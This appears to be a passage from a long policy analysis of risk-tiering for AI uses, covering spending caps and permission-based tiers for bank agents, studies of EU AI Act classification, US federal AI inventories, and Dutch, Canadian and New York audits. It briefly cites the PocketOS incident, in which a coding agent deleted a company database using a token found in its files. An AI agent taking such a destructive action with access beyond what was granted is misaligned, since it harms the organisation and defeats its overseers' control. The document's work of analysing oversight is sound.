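Caps address the problem of many small actions. The bank's payment system could stop the refund agent once it has paid $15,000 in an hour, until a supervisor reviews the payments. With an average refund of $30 and requests spread evenly over the day, the agent normally pays out $12,500 an hour, so the cap would rarely interrupt legitimate work. If a fault made the agent pay everyone $50, it would reach the cap after 300 refunds, or about 43 minutes. The supervisor might have to check the agent a few times a week instead of thousands of times a day.

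The cap has to be in the payment system, where the agent can't change it and where payments through other agents also count toward it. A separate cap of $100 per customer per month would stop people from splitting large claims. A fraudster who wanted $100,000 in one month would need 1,000 accounts, which the bank is much more likely to notice.

A cap on the total can't detect errors that leave the total unchanged. If the agent starts rejecting every complaint from customers who write in Spanish and pays others more generously, the hourly figure may look normal. Caps also do little when one action can cause the harm. PocketOS could have limited its agent to one deletion a day and still lost access to its database.

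### Tying the tier to permissions

A bank could set an agent's tier more directly by looking at its permissions. Agents that can only read data would go in the lowest tier, those that can make reversible changes in the middle one, and those that can do something irreversible or spend the bank's money in the top one. Every night, software could check each agent's tier against its permissions in the access system and flag any agent that had gained a new tool. Owners would also have a reason to give up permissions they don't need, because they would get a lighter review. Under a purpose-based scheme, spare permissions don't affect how much review an agent gets.

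The main difficulty is finding out what an agent can reach. In the PocketOS accident, a list of the permissions the company meant to grant would have missed the token in the agent's files. The bank therefore has to test the agent's actual access, including access through other agents, and repeat the test when the agent's environment changes. Hsu notes that the usual supervision of outside suppliers wouldn't settle this, because examiners would look at the vendor of the coding software, when the important question is how much authority the agent has inside the bank.

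The bank also can't tell much about scale from permissions. The refund agent had the same access at 100 refunds a day as at 10,000. A scheme based on permissions alone would put an agent that can spend $5 in the same tier as one that can move $5 million, so the bank still needs to consider the amounts. Permissions work best for setting a minimum tier. An agent that can do something irreversible never goes below that tier, but other criteria can move it higher.

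### Re-tiering when behaviour changes

A bank can also set the tier by purpose and permissions, then watch for signs that the tier no longer fits. For the refund agent, the bank could order a new assessment if daily volume doubles, the share of requests granted falls outside 58% to 67%, or the agent starts using a tool it has rarely used before. The new model that granted 75% of requests would trigger a reassessment on its first day. The growth from 100 refunds a day to 10,000 would trigger one when volume reached 200.

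Such triggers catch changes that nobody reported, including ones that nobody at the bank made. They work badly for slow changes if the bank only compares each week with the one before, because a share that rises by half a percentage point a week never looks unusual. The bank should instead compare the agent's current behaviour with its behaviour at the last review. It also needs enough staff to respond to alerts. If an alert waits three months for a reviewer, the agent keeps running in the wrong tier unless the bank reduces the agent's limits in the meantime.

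These methods fail in different circumstances, so the choice should depend on how the agent could do harm. The refund agent could do harm by making many small payments, so the hourly and per-customer caps provide most of the protection, and triggers can show when the caps need to change. A coding agent like the one at PocketOS needs tight permissions, a person's approval for deletions, and backups it can't reach. Moving the PocketOS agent to a higher tier would have helped only if that tier's review had found the token.

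## Do people and software classify the same use the same way?

Tiering works as intended only if different people put the same AI use in the same tier. Otherwise, the amount of review depends partly on who fills in the form. Most research on this concerns the EU's AI Act, whose risk classes are public and the same for every company.

### Unclassifiable, disputed or wrong

Studies of classification report three figures that people often mistake for one another: how many uses nobody could classify, how often raters disagree with each other, and how often a rating differs from a reference answer.

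Suppose two reviewers sort 100 of a company's uses into a high and a low tier. They set 10 aside because the forms leave out something important, and agree on 81 of the other 90. A specialist with all the facts finds that 9 of the 81 shared ratings are wrong. In each of the 9 disputed cases, one reviewer must be wrong, since there are only two tiers. Each reviewer is therefore wrong about 13.5 of the 90 uses on average, or 15%, even though they agree on 90% of them.

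Agreement also looks better than it is when most uses belong in one tier. If two reviewers each assign 80% of uses to the low tier and the rest to the high tier at random, they will agree on about 68% of all uses. Researchers often correct for this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With the same 80/20 split, 90% agreement gives an alpha of about 0.69. By convention, 0.8 or more is satisfactory, and anything below 0.67 is too low even for tentative conclusions.

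The error rate matters most for tiering, but it is the hardest to measure because researchers need to know the correct classification of each use. The Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet, so researchers have few official decisions to compare against and rely on substitutes, such as a lawyer's opinion or an example from the Act.

### 628 German startups

*Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), from the Munich non-profit appliedAI Institute for Europe, classifies the largest set of real products, with 2,451 uses from 628 German AI startups. An OpenAI model with web search collected descriptions of the uses from public websites. Five language models, including ChatGPT 4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then classified each use, and the program took the most common answer, or the lower class in a tie. Two reviewers checked every result, discussed any label that either of them rejected, and overruled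 the software if they thought it was wrong. Each startup got the class of its riskiest use.

The institute couldn't classify 69 startups, or 11%. Of the other 559, it put 142 (25.4%) in the high-risk class and 270 (48.3%) in the low-risk class. The remaining 147 (26.3%) had only transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot. In 2021 the European Commission had forecast that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. The institute concluded that this forecast does not apply to German startups.

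The figures don't fully support that conclusion, because the Commission's forecast was about applications and the institute counted companies. The startups averaged almost four uses each. If each of the 142 high-risk startups had only one high-risk use, those uses would make up about 6% of the total, near the bottom of the Commission's range. If all their uses were high-risk, the share would be about 25%. The institute reports only each startup's highest risk class, so the true figure could be anywhere in between.

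The institute also ignored the exemption for minor roles in Article 6(3), which makes its high-risk share too large. The final Digital Omnibus amendments narrow the definition of a safety component, which could lower the share further. The institute had expected no material change from the Omnibus, which it described as adjusting timelines rather than classification rules. The sample also affects the share, since a company built around AI is more likely to sell a diagnostic tool than a typical employer is to use one. The high-risk share of all 628 startups would be 23% if none of the 69 unclassified ones were high-risk, and 34% if all of them were.

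The reviewers couldn't classify many of these 69 because a fact was missing. One startup sold motion-capture software to sports organisations and clinics, but the reviewers couldn't tell whether it could also identify the people it tracked. Another offered an agent that scans the news. Transparency duties apply if the agent writes its own text, but may not if it only finds relevant articles. A third product predicts problems in batteries, and its class depends on whether a customer uses it for a safety function.

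### How often the software matched the reviewers

The institute's annex compares the software's label for each of the 559 startups with the reviewers' final decision.

| Reviewers' decision | Software: high-risk | Software: transparency duties | Software: low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk (142) | 142 | 0 | 0 |
| Transparency duties (147) | 6 | 140 | 1 |
| Low-risk (270) | 49 | 2 | 219 |

The reviewers and the software agreed on 501 startups, or 89.6%. In nearly all the mismatches, the software assigned a higher risk class than the reviewers did. It labelled 197 startups high-risk, and the reviewers moved 55 of them (28%) to a lower class. It never gave a lower label to a startup that the reviewers considered high-risk.

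Classifying each startup by its riskiest use probably explains much of this over-tiering. If the software wrongly labels 5% of low-risk uses as high-risk, a startup with four low-risk uses has about a 19% chance of at least one such error, and one is enough to put the startup in the high-risk tier. The reviewers corrected over-tiering for 18% of the low-risk startups. The software could therefore be much more accurate on single uses than the table suggests.

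In other ways, 89.6% may be too high. The reviewers saw the software's answer before giving their own, so they may have accepted some labels they wouldn't have chosen. That makes the two zeros in the high-risk row less reassuring, because a reviewer who sees "low-risk" and a plausible explanation has little reason to keep looking. The team also refined its instructions when the models repeatedly got a type of use wrong. The figure also leaves out the 69 hardest startups. Counting them as failures would lower it to 80% of all 628.

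The annex doesn't include how often the two reviewers disagreed, although the institute must have had this information, since every disagreement led to a discussion. Without it, readers can't tell whether the software disagreed with the reviewers more often than they disagreed with each other.

Putting a use in too high a tier could be expensive for these companies. The institute cites a 2021 estimate, prepared for the Commission, that a company with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to make one high-risk product comply. The median startup in each class had raised between €1.4 million and €2.4 million in total. A founder who relied on the software's label alone could spend a tenth or more of that money on duties that don't apply.

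### The 2023 study of the draft law

appliedAI found many more doubtful cases while the Act was still a draft. For *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), it examined 106 systems from ordinary business functions such as purchasing and customer service. It rated 19 of them (18%) high-risk, 44 (42%) low-risk and 42 (40%) unclear, and thought one might be prohibited. Depending on how the unclear cases turned out, the high-risk share could have been anything from 18% to 58%.

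Much of the doubt came from the wording of the drafts. Banks, for example, have a legal duty to look for money laundering, and appliedAI couldn't tell whether the software they use for this would count as law enforcement on behalf of the state. In other cases the drafts contradicted each other. appliedAI rated a system that detected cyberattacks on an energy organisation as high-risk under the Commission's draft, but noted that the Council's version would exclude it, because components used only for cybersecurity would no longer count as safety components.

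The fall from 40% unclear in 2023 to 11% in 2026 doesn't show that the final law is clearer, because the first figure counts systems in established companies and the second counts startups. Some of the 2023 cases were also unclear for reasons unrelated to the law. The *Risk Classification Database*, in which appliedAI Institute for Europe makes those cases public, lists missing details about the systems as one cause.

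### Where practitioners get stuck

Many of the people who have to classify AI systems are engineers and product managers, not lawyers. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025) studied 78 practitioners at one company with more than 100,000 employees. Participants used a web tool that turns the Act's rules into a series of questions with definitions and examples. They brought systems from their own work, such as software that checks live video from trains for signs of a fight.

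The researchers observed 11 participants and let the other 67 work alone. Ten of the 11 answered a follow-up survey, and five agreed that they felt confident classifying a system with the tool by themselves. That number might have been lower if the researchers had not sometimes explained a question when a participant asked.

Of the 67 people who worked alone, 21 (31%) reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine named the question about whether other EU product law covers the system and requires an outside body to assess it. That question is hard for an engineer who builds heating controls, because answering it requires knowing which of 20 sets of rules might apply and what each one demands.

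The observed group also struggled with basic terms, including "AI system" and "safety component". The Act defines a safety component differently from some of the product laws it refers to, such as the EU's machinery rules, so someone who knows the machinery definition well could apply it to the wrong question without noticing. Several participants also misread the question about prohibited practices and thought about how somebody might misuse their system instead of what they intended it for. This would tend to push their answers towards a higher risk classification.

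Schnitzer and colleagues measured participants' difficulty and confidence, but not their error rate. They saw some participants choose the wrong class, but didn't count these cases or check all 78 answers against a reference. So we can't tell how many of the 46 people who reported no difficulty, or of the 21 who struggled, were right. Difficulty can even be a good sign, because a person who doesn't realise that "safety component" has a special meaning will find the question easy.

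### A decision tree for non-lawyers

In *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues (2024) asked 16 people who work in fields related to AI, 7 with a legal background and 9 without, to classify eight short descriptions of AI systems. Each participant classified four using extracts from the draft Act and the other four using a decision tree with 20 questions. Half of the descriptions were "obvious" cases that the draft mentioned, such as a spam filter, so the researchers could mark those answers right or wrong.

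| | Correct without the tree | Correct with the tree |
|---|---|---|
| No legal background | 61.1% | 66.7% |
| Legal background | 71.4% | 78.6% |

With the tree, each group got only one more answer right, which could easily be luck. Given the design of the experiment, the percentages correspond to an increase from 11 to 12 correct answers out of 18 for the non-lawyers, and from 10 to 11 out of 14 for the lawyers. More importantly, people who work with AI, including lawyers, got about three in ten of the obvious cases wrong.

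Across all 16 participants, the decision tree raised agreement on the obvious cases from an alpha of 0.32 to 0.44. On the harder cases, agreement fell from 0.23 to 0.09, barely better than chance. One likely reason is that the tree's first question is whether the system could cause significant harm to fundamental rights and EU values. People who weigh those values differently take different branches at that step, and the later questions can't return them to the same path.

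One of the harder cases was a system that measures a truck driver's fatigue and plays a sound to make the driver keep going. Participants had read the same sentence and the same law, but some thought the system violated human dignity and should be prohibited, while others thought it would benefit drivers and employers and rated it high-risk. Several participants with a background in ethics tended to rate every system as prohibited, so the mix of people on a review panel could change its results.

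### Language models as classifiers

A company with hundreds of AI uses might prefer that software assign the tiers. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026) tested this on 339 invented AI systems. One language model wrote each description to fit a given risk class, and a smaller one, Mistral Small 3.2, tried to identify the class using relevant passages from the Act.

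| Intended class | Descriptions | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 89% |
| High-risk | 86 | 88% |
| Limited risk | 84 | 88% |
| Minimal risk | 99 | 29% |
| All | 339 | 71% |

Minimal risk is the lowest class, so the model over-tiered all of the roughly 70 minimal-risk systems it got wrong. Most probably ended up in the next class up, "limited", because the model used that label far too often. Such a mistake might lead a company to send its users an unnecessary notice, which is much less burdensome than wrongly treating a product as high-risk.

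No lawyer wrote the answer key used to score these results. If the first model was told to write a high-risk description, "high-risk" counted as the correct answer even if the description didn't fit. Davvetas and colleagues acknowledge some doubtful cases, including a system that manipulates social media to influence how people vote. It is labeled high-risk, but they say it could count as prohibited. A classifier that answered "prohibited" would be marked wrong, even though that answer is defensible. Mistral Small 3.2 is also far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

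Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, used a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, to extract facts from the documentation of two real open-source systems. A fixed set of rules, not the model, then determined the risk class, which was "high-risk" for both. Five experts in AI ethics all agreed about the first system, which ranks CVs. The second outlines organs in medical scans and predicts characteristics of the patient's body. Three experts considered it high-risk, one thought it was prohibited, and one couldn't tell.

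Two systems are too few to give an accuracy rate, and the experts weren't lawyers and had seen the tool's answer first. But the experiment does show that a classifier may have few facts about a system. The rules could use up to 44, and the documentation left 38 of them unknown for the first system and 39 for the second. The researchers had chosen systems whose documents contained the facts that decide the class. With ordinary documentation, even a stronger model would have to guess or ask for missing facts.

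*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tested five specialised assistants and three general-purpose baselines on 110 questions about the Act. Only two of the five consistently did better than the baselines. The test didn't measure how well they classify uses, but the result is a reason not to assume that a product sold for compliance will do this better than an ordinary model with web search.

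The evidence so far suggests that software puts uses in too high a tier more often than too low a one. It could be useful for a first pass if people check every high label and also classify a sample of the low-tier uses without seeing the software's answer.

### What better guidance can settle

Guidance helps most when people disagree about what a word means. In 2023, the drafts differed on whether cybersecurity software is a safety component, and one sentence settled the question. The Commission could also settle the question that stopped nine of the 67 practitioners, with a table showing when each of the 20 sets of product rules requires an outside assessment. Schnitzer and colleagues recommend an official catalogue of classified examples. Their participants opened definitions and examples most often, while references to the legal text were the least useful.

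The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 contain many such examples, but the German startup study and both studies of practitioners were done before the guidelines came out. Repeating one of those studies with the guidelines would show how much they help. The guidelines can't fix every problem of wording, though, because if two laws define "safety component" differently, only lawmakers can make the definitions match.

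Guidance also can't supply missing facts. Even if the Commission explains biometric identification well, a reviewer still has to find out whether the motion-capture software can recognise people. The startup study relied on public descriptions, but a company about to buy the software can ask the vendor. The company's share of unclassifiable uses should therefore be lower than 11%, provided it includes the right questions on its form.

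Some apparent disagreements disappear when people classify uses instead of products. The appliedAI Institute for Europe gives the example of software that predicts when machines need maintenance. It may be low-risk in a factory but high-risk for wind turbines, which can count as critical infrastructure. Two reviewers who classify the product differently could both be right if they have different uses in mind, and the company should then record two uses.

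Disagreements about values are the hardest to remove. An authority could rule that software may not push tired drivers to keep going, and reviewers would then classify that system the same way. But they would still disagree about the next system without a ruling, because they differ about how serious the harm is, not about what the law says. Whoever settles such cases should record the reasons so that the organisation can treat similar uses alike.

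Organisations should be careful not to pursue agreement for its own sake. A rule that every AI use in human resources is high-risk would produce almost perfect agreement, but it would also put interview-scheduling software in the top tier.

An organisation can test whether its reviewers disagree because they lack facts or because they read the definitions differently. Two reviewers could rate 40 uses separately, then rate them again after receiving the same additional facts about each one. If they disagree about 12 uses the first time and 4 the second, missing facts caused most of the disagreement, and a form that asks for those facts will help more than better definitions.

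## What have audits and public inventories found?

Auditors usually check an organisation's records instead of rating its AI uses themselves, and they can find several kinds of fault. Suppose an agency uses software to screen benefit claims. If the agency left the software off its inventory, the software has no tier. If the inventory lists it as low-tier, the agency has under-tiered it. If the agency gave it a high tier but never tested it, claimants are no safer even though the tier is right. Auditors have published a good deal about missing entries and missing tests, but much less about wrong tiers.

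### The US federal inventory

US federal agencies, apart from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, must publish their AI uses every year. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses individually. Agencies rated 445 of them (12%) as high-impact under M-25-21, and marked another 110 (3%) as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. These counts come from AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which rebuilt the register from OMB's data file. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) also gives 445. Searching the file for "high-impact" produces an incorrect count of 555, because the label on the other 110 also contains that phrase.

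Brookings puts the growth since 2024 at 69%, and Government Executive puts it at 105%. The figures probably differ because Government Executive starts from an earlier, smaller count for 2024.

| Agency | Uses | High-impact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
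| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |
| All agencies | 3,611 | 445 | 12% |

The gap between Veterans Affairs (VA) and Health and Human Services (HHS) is the hardest to explain. Brookings counts 166 VA uses and 89 HHS uses that support health or medical services. According to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.' It stands out*, HHS has two high-impact uses, and neither diagnoses or treats anyone. One checks the identity of adults who apply to care for unaccompanied migrant children, and the other verifies identities in a system for eligibility workers.

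The gap exists partly because VA runs hospitals, while HHS mostly funds, regulates and studies health care. But rebuttals explain little of HHS's low figure, because it marked only 13 other uses as presumed high-impact. It seldom decides that a use is on OMB's list in the first place. One planned tool would read essays from applicants for health-care scholarships and "do the first cut at scoring". HHS put it in the stricter category in 2024, but the 2025 entry has neither a high-impact label nor a rebuttal. HHS didn't answer FedScoop's questions, and FedScoop cautions that the entries alone don't show whether the ratings are wrong.

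Rebuttals matter more at Homeland Security (DHS), which, like Justice, does a lot of law enforcement. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that in January 2026 DHS had 51 active high-impact uses, 46 that it had presumed high-impact but determined not to be, and 108 others. High-impact uses therefore made up 25% of its active uses. If DHS had rebutted none of the presumptions, the share would have been 47%. An agency's reading of one phrase, "a principal basis", can change its figures by that much. The 47% is well above the 36% at Justice, but the comparison is rough because Justice may have rebutted some presumptions too.

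NASA's count of one high-impact use is easier to accept, since a NASA spokeswoman says in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that most of the agency's AI is still in research. NASA initially thought three uses might be high-impact but concluded after an assessment that they were not.

### Uses that agencies ruled out

An agency can be right to rebut a presumption, because OMB's list works by category and so includes some uses that hardly affect a decision. An agency that never rebutted one would probably be putting some uses in too high a tier. A rebuttal is sound if the agency's reason fits the use.

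One of the 110 is ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses it to extract addresses from documents such as warrants and criminal records. DHS decided that ELITE isn't high-impact because its outputs are "limited to normalized address data" and don't serve as a principal basis for decisions. But DHS's inventory entry, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, also lists "higher-quality leads" for deportation officers as a benefit. The rating is defensible if officers check each address against the original document before they act on it, but without that check, a wrong address could lead them to a stranger's home.

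Two others come from the HHS office that cares for unaccompanied children. The first extracts information about parents from notices that border officials send when they separate a family. In 2024 HHS called this use safety-impacting. A year later it concluded that the tool was "narrowly focused on extracting key data points" and that its outputs weren't a principal basis for decisions. That may be correct if staff also read the notice, but a missed detail could delay the search for a child's parents.

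The second tool reads forms that raise concerns about the safety of children who have left the office's care. The office received hundreds of these forms a day and had a backlog. According to a very similar 2024 entry, the AI would also recommend which forms to handle first, but the new entry doesn't mention priorities. An outsider can't tell whether HHS removed that function or only the sentence describing it. If HHS removed the function, the lower rating makes sense because the software no longer influences which child gets help first, but otherwise the use is as consequential as before.

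Researchers object to the wording as well as its application. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that "principal basis" is "extremely narrow as a definition". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, would rather ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, because that is easier to determine. But her test would also make many clerical tools high-impact, including some that only copy a date from one form to another.

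Hiring guidance from OPM, the government's personnel agency, may offer a better test. Under *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, an output is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result. An agency could publish evidence for each of those steps. For ELITE, that might be the share of addresses that officers compared with the source document, and how many they corrected. The published reasons are much less detailed. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, complained that HHS's are "only two sentences long".

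Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of the 207 that agencies had put in the stricter categories in 2024, 175 (85%) kept a high rating and 32 lost it, while eight other uses gained one. For more than half of the 32, agencies argued that the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision. The excess of downgrades over upgrades could be a sign of under-tiering, but the test had also changed. By Brookings' account, the 2024 rules covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome, so some uses could have met the old test and failed the new one.

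DHS may have corrected at least one rating that critics considered too low. Just Security, a law and policy site, objected that DHS had rated an ICE translation tool as not affecting rights, although agents would probably use it to explain people's rights and deadlines to them. By July 2026, DHS's inventory listed a real-time translation service at ICE as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). That service may be a different tool from the one Just Security criticized.

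The July update also contained new downgrades, which the count of 110 doesn't include. DHS lowered the rating of a visa database that uses facial recognition to detect fraud, explaining that the database works as an advanced search function. It also lowered the rating of a mobile identity service for travellers, but gave no reason and deleted what it had reported about safeguards. Since M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a justification, the second entry is deficient even if the lower rating is right.

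### Chat tools at Veterans Affairs

The closest thing to an audited case of under-tiering comes from VA, the agency with the most high-impact uses. VA lets staff use two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, with patient information, and rated neither as high-impact. The VA inspector general's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined how clinicians use them. Of the 135 prompts that staff had shared in an internal app, the inspectors classed 79 as clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summaries.

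VA was also testing Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts notes for the medical record. VA rated the scribe as high-impact, so it needs testing before launch, an impact assessment and continuous monitoring. Most of the clinical prompts in the chat tools did a similar job without these safeguards. VA rated either the scribe too high or the clinical use of the chat tools too low.

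The inspectors favoured the second explanation. VA's AI leaders had compared the chat tools to search engines, but the inspectors called the analogy flawed because chat tools, unlike search engines, write new text that can end up in a patient's record. One leader said the official guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". That can work if the clinician knows which errors to look for, but VA neither selected nor tested the prompts.

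The inspectors recommended that VA evaluate whether the scribe's safeguards should also apply to the chat tools, but they didn't formally overrule the rating. VA agreed to the recommendation, with a target date of April 2027. The 79 prompts aren't a random sample, because people chose which ones to share, and VA can't measure how widely staff use the tools for clinical work.

The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts and documents. They judged that this use was not high-impact because their teams don't rely on AI as the principal basis for decisions. VA had given the tool a single rating that covered both the inspectors' use and clinical use.

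### What happened after a high rating

A high-impact rating protects people only if the agency does the required work, and the inventory has little evidence that agencies had done it. According to AI Analytics, agencies reported completed pre-deployment testing for 45 of the 445 high-impact uses. They reported an established appeal process for 16 and considered appeals not applicable to another 34. For each safeguard, agencies gave no answer for about 71% of the uses.

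A blank field doesn't prove that an agency did nothing, and many of the 445 uses weren't running yet. But Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses also lacked some required information. VA later completed the fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. If OMB's file predates that update, up to 90 of the blanks are out of date, and the share of uses without an answer could be as low as 51%.

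Some of the most serious uses were already rated high-impact but were running without the safeguards, so moving them to a higher tier would not have fixed this. Immigration officers had been using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people by their faces or fingerprints, since May 2025. Both ICE and the border agency rated it high-impact. FedScoop reported that in January 2026 ICE still had no finished impact assessment, appropriate fail-safe or appeal process for the app. Hansen reported for the news site MeriTalk that none of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a completed impact assessment.

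FedScoop contacted 28 agencies around the compliance deadline of 3 April 2026. It found that VA had moved four uses back to pre-deployment or retired them. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, although NASA's own inventory showed that an independent review was unfinished. DHS and Justice had posted no update.

Other agencies lowered the rating. The Department of Energy reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses, which were versions of Copilot at a national laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records management system. The timing looks bad because a lower rating removes the duties just as they fall due, but the new ratings could still be right. An office assistant at a laboratory may well be a low-tier use if staff don't rely on it for consequential decisions, which VA's clinicians may have done.

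Waivers appear to be rare. FedScoop found one in use, for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work. The Department of Energy waived the tool's independent review, although it had also rated the tool as not high-impact, which meant it didn't need a waiver.

DHS filled in most of its safeguards by July, but it moved a high-impact licence plate reader from deployed back to pilot status without giving a reason. DHS had said the reader became operational in September 2025, so it is at least debatable whether the exemption for small, short pilots applies.

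### Uses missing from the list

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has looked mainly at whether inventories are complete and accurate. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reported that 15 of 20 agencies' inventories had incomplete or inaccurate data. According to GAO (2026), the Small Business Administration didn't publish its first inventory until March 2026, and its officials couldn't work out why it hadn't done so earlier.

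GAO's most detailed findings concern the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which had 126 active uses on its internal list in June 2025. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies faults in 62 entries, such as a missing status or no stated benefit. It also identifies uses that weren't on the list, including several tools that help investigators gather online information for criminal cases, and a contractor's software that uses biometrics to verify taxpayers' identities. Some officials didn't know that the rules applied to AI from contractors, and others hadn't known that the contractor used AI.

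Even a few of these omissions matter, because OMB presumes several law enforcement uses to be high-impact, and leaving such uses out makes an agency's share of high-impact uses look lower than it is. An auditor who checked only the ratings of listed uses would not find the missing ones.

An inventory can also hide uses by grouping them in one entry. The IRS built software to choose tax returns for research audits. Two other units later used it to choose returns for audits of suspected non-compliance, but the inventory listed all three uses in one entry. GAO wanted separate entries so that the IRS could judge whether each use was high-impact. The IRS disagreed, saying that all three had a similar goal. GAO has the better argument for tiering, because a person whose return the IRS picks for research is in a different position from someone it suspects of underpaying.

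Finding such problems takes staff. The IRS began reviewing each entry for quality in 2024 but suspended the reviews in early 2025 after cuts to the team that did them.

### The Dutch audit and Canada's scores

In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations to list their AI systems and estimate each one's risk class under the EU's AI Act. They reported 433 systems, 120 of them in use, and classed 30 of the 433 (7%) as high-risk. The full report in Dutch, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2024), found no demonstrable risk assessment for 54% of the systems (28% had none, and for 26% it was unknown whether one had been made). The 54% includes experiments and abandoned projects, so the share among systems in use may differ. Organisations had not assessed the risks of a third of the systems they considered high-risk.

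The English summary of the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) warns that organisations have an incentive to classify systems as low-risk, since the strict requirements then don't apply. The auditors didn't show that anyone acted on this incentive. They relied on what organisations reported and didn't check whether the classifications were correct.

The low count of high-risk systems isn't strong evidence here either that systems were placed in too low a tier. The organisations reported 82 systems for inspection and enforcement, nearly three times the number in the high-risk class, but the EU's high-risk list doesn't cover all such systems. For example, one experiment tries to predict fraudulent shipments of manure.

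The Dutch government made each organisation responsible for classifying its own systems correctly and offered help such as guides and a consultation hour, according to answers to parliament published by Officiële Bekendmakingen. Outsiders can check few of these classifications. Only 22 of the 433 systems were in the public algorithm register in 2024, and in August 2025 the cabinet acknowledged that progress on registration was still insufficient, according to Privacy-Web's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI en algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025).

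Canada's public scores make a stricter check possible. An auditor could take the published assessment of the system that helps manage Employment Insurance claims and answer the questions again with the system's staff. Adding up the published points again would catch arithmetic errors, but not a question the department wrongly answered "no". The system has 30 risk points, and the lowest level ends at 42. To move it up a level, the auditor would have to find at least 13 points that the department had missed, about the maximum for five average questions. One mistaken answer is unlikely to change this system's level, although it could change the level of a system with 41 points.

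### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 leaves even more decisions to the organisations it covers. An employer that uses an automated tool for hiring or promotion must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish it and notify candidates, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains. But the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, which the city's rules define as tools whose score is the only criterion, counts for more than any other or overrides people's conclusions. The employer decides whether its own tool meets this definition, and doesn't have to publish its reasoning.

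For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look up 391 employers. The students found published bias audits from 18 (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). The other employers may have broken the law, used no such tool, or decided that their tool fell outside the definition. The researchers called this "null compliance" because a missing notice doesn't show which explanation is correct.

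The city's enforcement did little to separate these cases. A State Comptroller audit covering July 2023 to June 2025 found it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases, which suggests that the outcome depended heavily on who did the checking.

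The department had relied mostly on complaints, and received two in two years. The Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), notes that applicants often don't know when an AI tool screens them, so few know to complain. People who did call the city's hotline might not have reached the right office, since 75% of the auditors' test calls about the law were misrouted.

The 17 cases don't measure how often employers wrongly excluded a tool, because an employer may accept that its tool is covered and still forget to post the audit. To find wrong exclusions, the city would need to see how recruiters use the scores, for instance by comparing the software's ranking with the list of people they invited.

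### Linking harm to a low tier

Few public cases connect a low rating to later harm, partly because showing the connection requires a published rating, a recorded incident and proof that both concern the same use. The football match that Copilot invented for West Midlands Police and the deletion of PocketOS's database are well-documented failures, but neither has a published rating.

NBC News reported that an error in an AI résumé-screening tool at ICE had sent new recruits to offices without training. ICE's inventory listed a résumé-screening tool rated high-impact, but FedScoop couldn't establish whether it was the same one. ICE had retired the listed tool by July.

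VA has published ratings and runs a large incident-reporting system that receives about 180,000 submissions a year. The inspectors searched the system for mentions of AI and found none. This is weak evidence of safety, because the system had no category for AI, and staff may record a wrong diagnosis without knowing that software drafted the note. In a study that VA OIG cites, AI-generated clinical notes had a hallucination rate of 1.5%, and 44% of those errors could have affected diagnosis or treatment if nobody had corrected them. Thousands of VA staff are interested in the tools, so some errors there seem likely. VA now plans to add an AI category to the system.

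Banks have been tiering models for longer than most organisations, but their ratings are usually internal. US supervisors also treat examination findings as confidential, so outsiders may not learn when an examiner tells a bank to move a lending model up a tier. In Kiritz and colleagues' study, the firms that got into trouble over simple but risky models may have put those models in too low a tier, or chosen the right tier and skipped the review.

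## Who assigns the tier, and how is a wrong one caught?

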